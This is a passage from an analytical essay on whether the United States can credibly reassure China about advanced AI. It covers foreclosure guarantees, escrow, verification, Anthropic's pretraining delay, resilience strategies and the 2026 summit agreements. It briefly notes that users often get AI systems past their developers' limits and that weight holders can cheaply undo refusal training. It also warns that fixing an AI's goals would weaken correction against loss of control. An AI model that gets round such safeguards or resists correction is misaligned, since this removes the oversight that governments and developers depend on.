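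The task is much harder if China thinks being trampled would be ten times as bad as a preventive war. The limit for *q* is then 10%, and China would have to believe the chance of American aggression was 11% or less. But if China shared Fearon's doubts and saw only a 20% chance that a decisive advantage was possible, it could tolerate a 53% chance of American aggression. An American government that relies on promises therefore has good reason not to boast that AI will bring it dominance.

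If China expects to catch up within a few years, it may need to trust America's promise of restraint only until then.

### What Washington could do

Some measures need no new technology. The United States could have AI developers write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specifications, the documents that describe how a system should behave. It could appoint officials with a record of restraint, or give Congress more control over the use of force.

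Such laws would need careful drafting. A 2014 bill would have required presidents to consult Congress about significant armed conflicts, which it defined as combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An attack by AI-controlled weapons might fall outside this definition because it could involve no soldiers and last only hours. Presidents normally have to tell Congress's intelligence committees about a covert action before it begins, but exceptions allow them to tell only a few senior members, or to delay.

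Chinese leaders may also doubt that Congress could restrain a president in a crisis. The Trump administration said it did not need congressional approval to bomb Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. New rules for AI-designed weapons could backfire by suggesting that such weapons were on the way. Patell and Guest think that each of these measures would probably be inadequate alone but that several together might be enough.

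A stronger approach, called a foreclosure guarantee, makes trampling difficult or impossible. Developers might remove an AI system's ability to design decisive weapons, or train it to refuse requests to design them, even from its own government. But users often get AI systems to do things that their developers tried to prevent. A system useful for science in general might also invent something that the armed forces could use without the system's help.

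Each system may also help to build its successor, so the guarantee would have to pass from one generation to the next. Developers could try to make it permanent, but that would mean making the AI's goals hard to change, and the ability to correct those goals is one of the main protections against loss of control. A measure that reassured China about American intentions could therefore make an accident more likely.

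Patell and Guest also describe several mechanisms that they consider speculative:

- **Escrow.** The United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. If it attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy them. Iran's strikes in the Gulf show one drawback, which is that chips abroad may be easier for an enemy to hit.
- **Active shields.** These are weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. Their owner might trick them into detecting an attack that had not happened. A missile that disables itself over a rival's territory would be simpler, because it needs to know only where it is.
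- **Automatic degradation.** An American first strike would trigger the shutdown of important American assets, such as military data centres. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a similar "snapback": a complaint started a clock, and United Nations sanctions returned unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

The United States is very unlikely to accept any of these today. They would give other parties power over its defences, and a rival might fake the signal that triggers the shutdown. A government that agreed to such terms might also face demands for further concessions unrelated to its rivals' survival.

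### What inspectors would have to show

Inspectors can check a country's equipment more easily than its intentions. To verify that a country is not building superintelligence, they would have to account for its large stocks of chips and rule out secret data centres. This is difficult, but chips and power lines are physical things that inspectors can look for.

Inspectors would need to look inside a developer's company to confirm that it had slowed down. If the developer had promised to wait 60 days before using a new model for AI research, they would have to know when the model was ready and which models its researchers were using. American evaluators could check this, but China would want its own inspectors or a method that both governments trusted.

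A promise not to trample others requires the most evidence. Patell and Guest say adversaries would have to believe that the powerful AI systems they know about cannot or will not help with trampling, and that there are no others. Testing a system once would not be enough, because anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can cheaply undo much of its training to refuse requests. Inspectors would have to show that nobody had done so since the test, without learning how to build a similar system.

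A limit on building advanced AI is therefore much easier to verify than a promise about how it will be used. The promise might still matter alongside a limit, because the rival would then have less to take on trust.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the reasons, which were to allow time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident had prompted the decision.

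Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic has also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that make models more capable to projects such as alignment. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks*.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects a far smaller effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates a median delay to dangerous capabilities of 2 to 3 days, though this is probably a slight underestimate. Anthropic has delayed one training run but has not stopped its research.

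A shorter wait could achieve more if the company repeated it. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve later ones, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. A 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days, well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

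Anthropic's pause of two or three days is too short to help China catch up, so it gives China very little to exploit but also little reason to feel safer.

China also can't easily tell what the pause involves. One reader of the announcement asked whether it might be "safety-washing", since Anthropic could have just finished pretraining other models and be using its chips for later stages of training. Another thought a whistleblower would expose a sham. Transferring staff makes the decision a greater sacrifice, but Anthropic makes that sacrifice up front, whatever it does later, and a company that wanted to help the United States dominate might make it too.

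The security work might even worry Beijing. It makes American models harder to steal, and *The Manhattan Trap* warned that a rival that cannot catch up by stealing may turn to force. In the same essay Amodei wrote that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build AI first, so a Chinese official could reasonably see the delay as a way to protect the American lead.

Anthropic also cannot make promises for the US government, which could turn to another supplier. The Pentagon has given AI contracts to Google, OpenAI and xAI as well. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that companies and countries are under pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, because those tools do not exist yet.

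A company can help by testing such tools. If outside evaluators could confirm that Anthropic kept to its 14-day wait, governments would have a rule with some track record to put into an agreement.

Lifland wants the United States to go much further and pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing. The pause would be a far stronger signal than six weeks at one company, because the United States would visibly be using up its lead. But China could exploit it far more easily, and with a lead of 6 to 12 months, the talks would have to move quickly.

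### Strategies that leave research alone

Some analysts would rather make a country's lead in AI less frightening to its rivals than slow AI research. Under Mazarr's proposed strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects and would work together against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it meant to subjugate others.

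Because promises between the United States and China are weak, the strategy also calls for better intelligence on Chinese AI and enough American investment to avoid falling decisively behind. Its main element is resilience, which means the United States would disperse, harden and defend its AI infrastructure and prepare the rest of society for cyberattacks and other disasters.

Making an AI project harder to destroy reduces a rival's reward for attacking it. Suppose China sees a 50% chance that an American project will ruin China, and thinks a strike would have an 80% chance of stopping the project. A strike would then lower the chance of ruin from 50% to 10%. If dispersing the project cuts the strike's chance of success to 20%, a strike would lower the chance of ruin only to 40%, for about the same risk of war. Dispersal can reduce the reward for attacking even if China does not trust the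 United States, though China may remain just as afraid.

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy, which RAND published in April 2026, aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it. The United States would protect its AI industry and develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI weapons. A country that could survive a rival's breakthrough could wait and see, as Jervis argued about the hydrogen bomb. The strategy might therefore help most by preventing an American attack, since a sudden Chinese lead would alarm Washington less.

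The same defences could make a US lead in AI look more like a decisive advantage to China, because the United States would also be well protected against retaliation. The strategies are safest if both countries become resilient, and especially if both keep nuclear forces that can survive an attack.

Resilience may also conflict with verification. Mazarr would have the United States hide and disperse parts of its AI industry while learning as much as possible about China's. If China did the same, each government would know less about the other, and inspectors would struggle to rule out secret projects. A better compromise would be for both sides to harden their sites and declare them.

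If superintelligence came suddenly, and not gradually as Mazarr expects, defences designed for today's weapons might fail. Research would also continue at full speed, so neither strategy would do much to keep a developer from losing control of its own system.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

The United States and China agreed at their May summit in Beijing to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Their written accounts of the summit differed on other subjects. The American fact sheet said the presidents had agreed that Iran could not have a nuclear weapon, but Chinese statements did not confirm this, as Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) reports.

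Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and commentators thought the United States wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. A government that offers restraint risks looking weak in the same way, which could encourage its rival to speed up.

The White House and China's State Council each published a statement on the September summit in Washington, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. According to both, the countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by or in November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. Neither quoted passage limits what either country may build or how it may use AI.

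The American text uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese text uses "AI". The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The difference hardly matters for a hotline, but it would matter a great deal in a treaty that banned superintelligence in the strict sense.

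The presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

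A government can easily give a spoken assurance and later forget it. A government that publishes its promise at least risks its reputation by breaking it, but even a written promise about military decisions would be hard to verify because it concerns software and procedures inside each country's armed forces.

Talks can be useful before they produce binding limits. Patell and Guest point out that diplomats can find out whether a rival feels reassured, and that regular meetings give the rival fresh evidence about whether intentions are changing. The talks also need the right people. When the United States and China met in Geneva in 2024, the United States sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends avoiding this mismatch in the new dialogue. It also says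 the governments have to settle how the dialogue relates to chip export controls.

The incident channel is the most practical result so far. The players in RAND's exercises had wanted such a channel in place before any crisis. The two governments were still developing the channel on 12 November, nearly seven weeks after announcing it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026).
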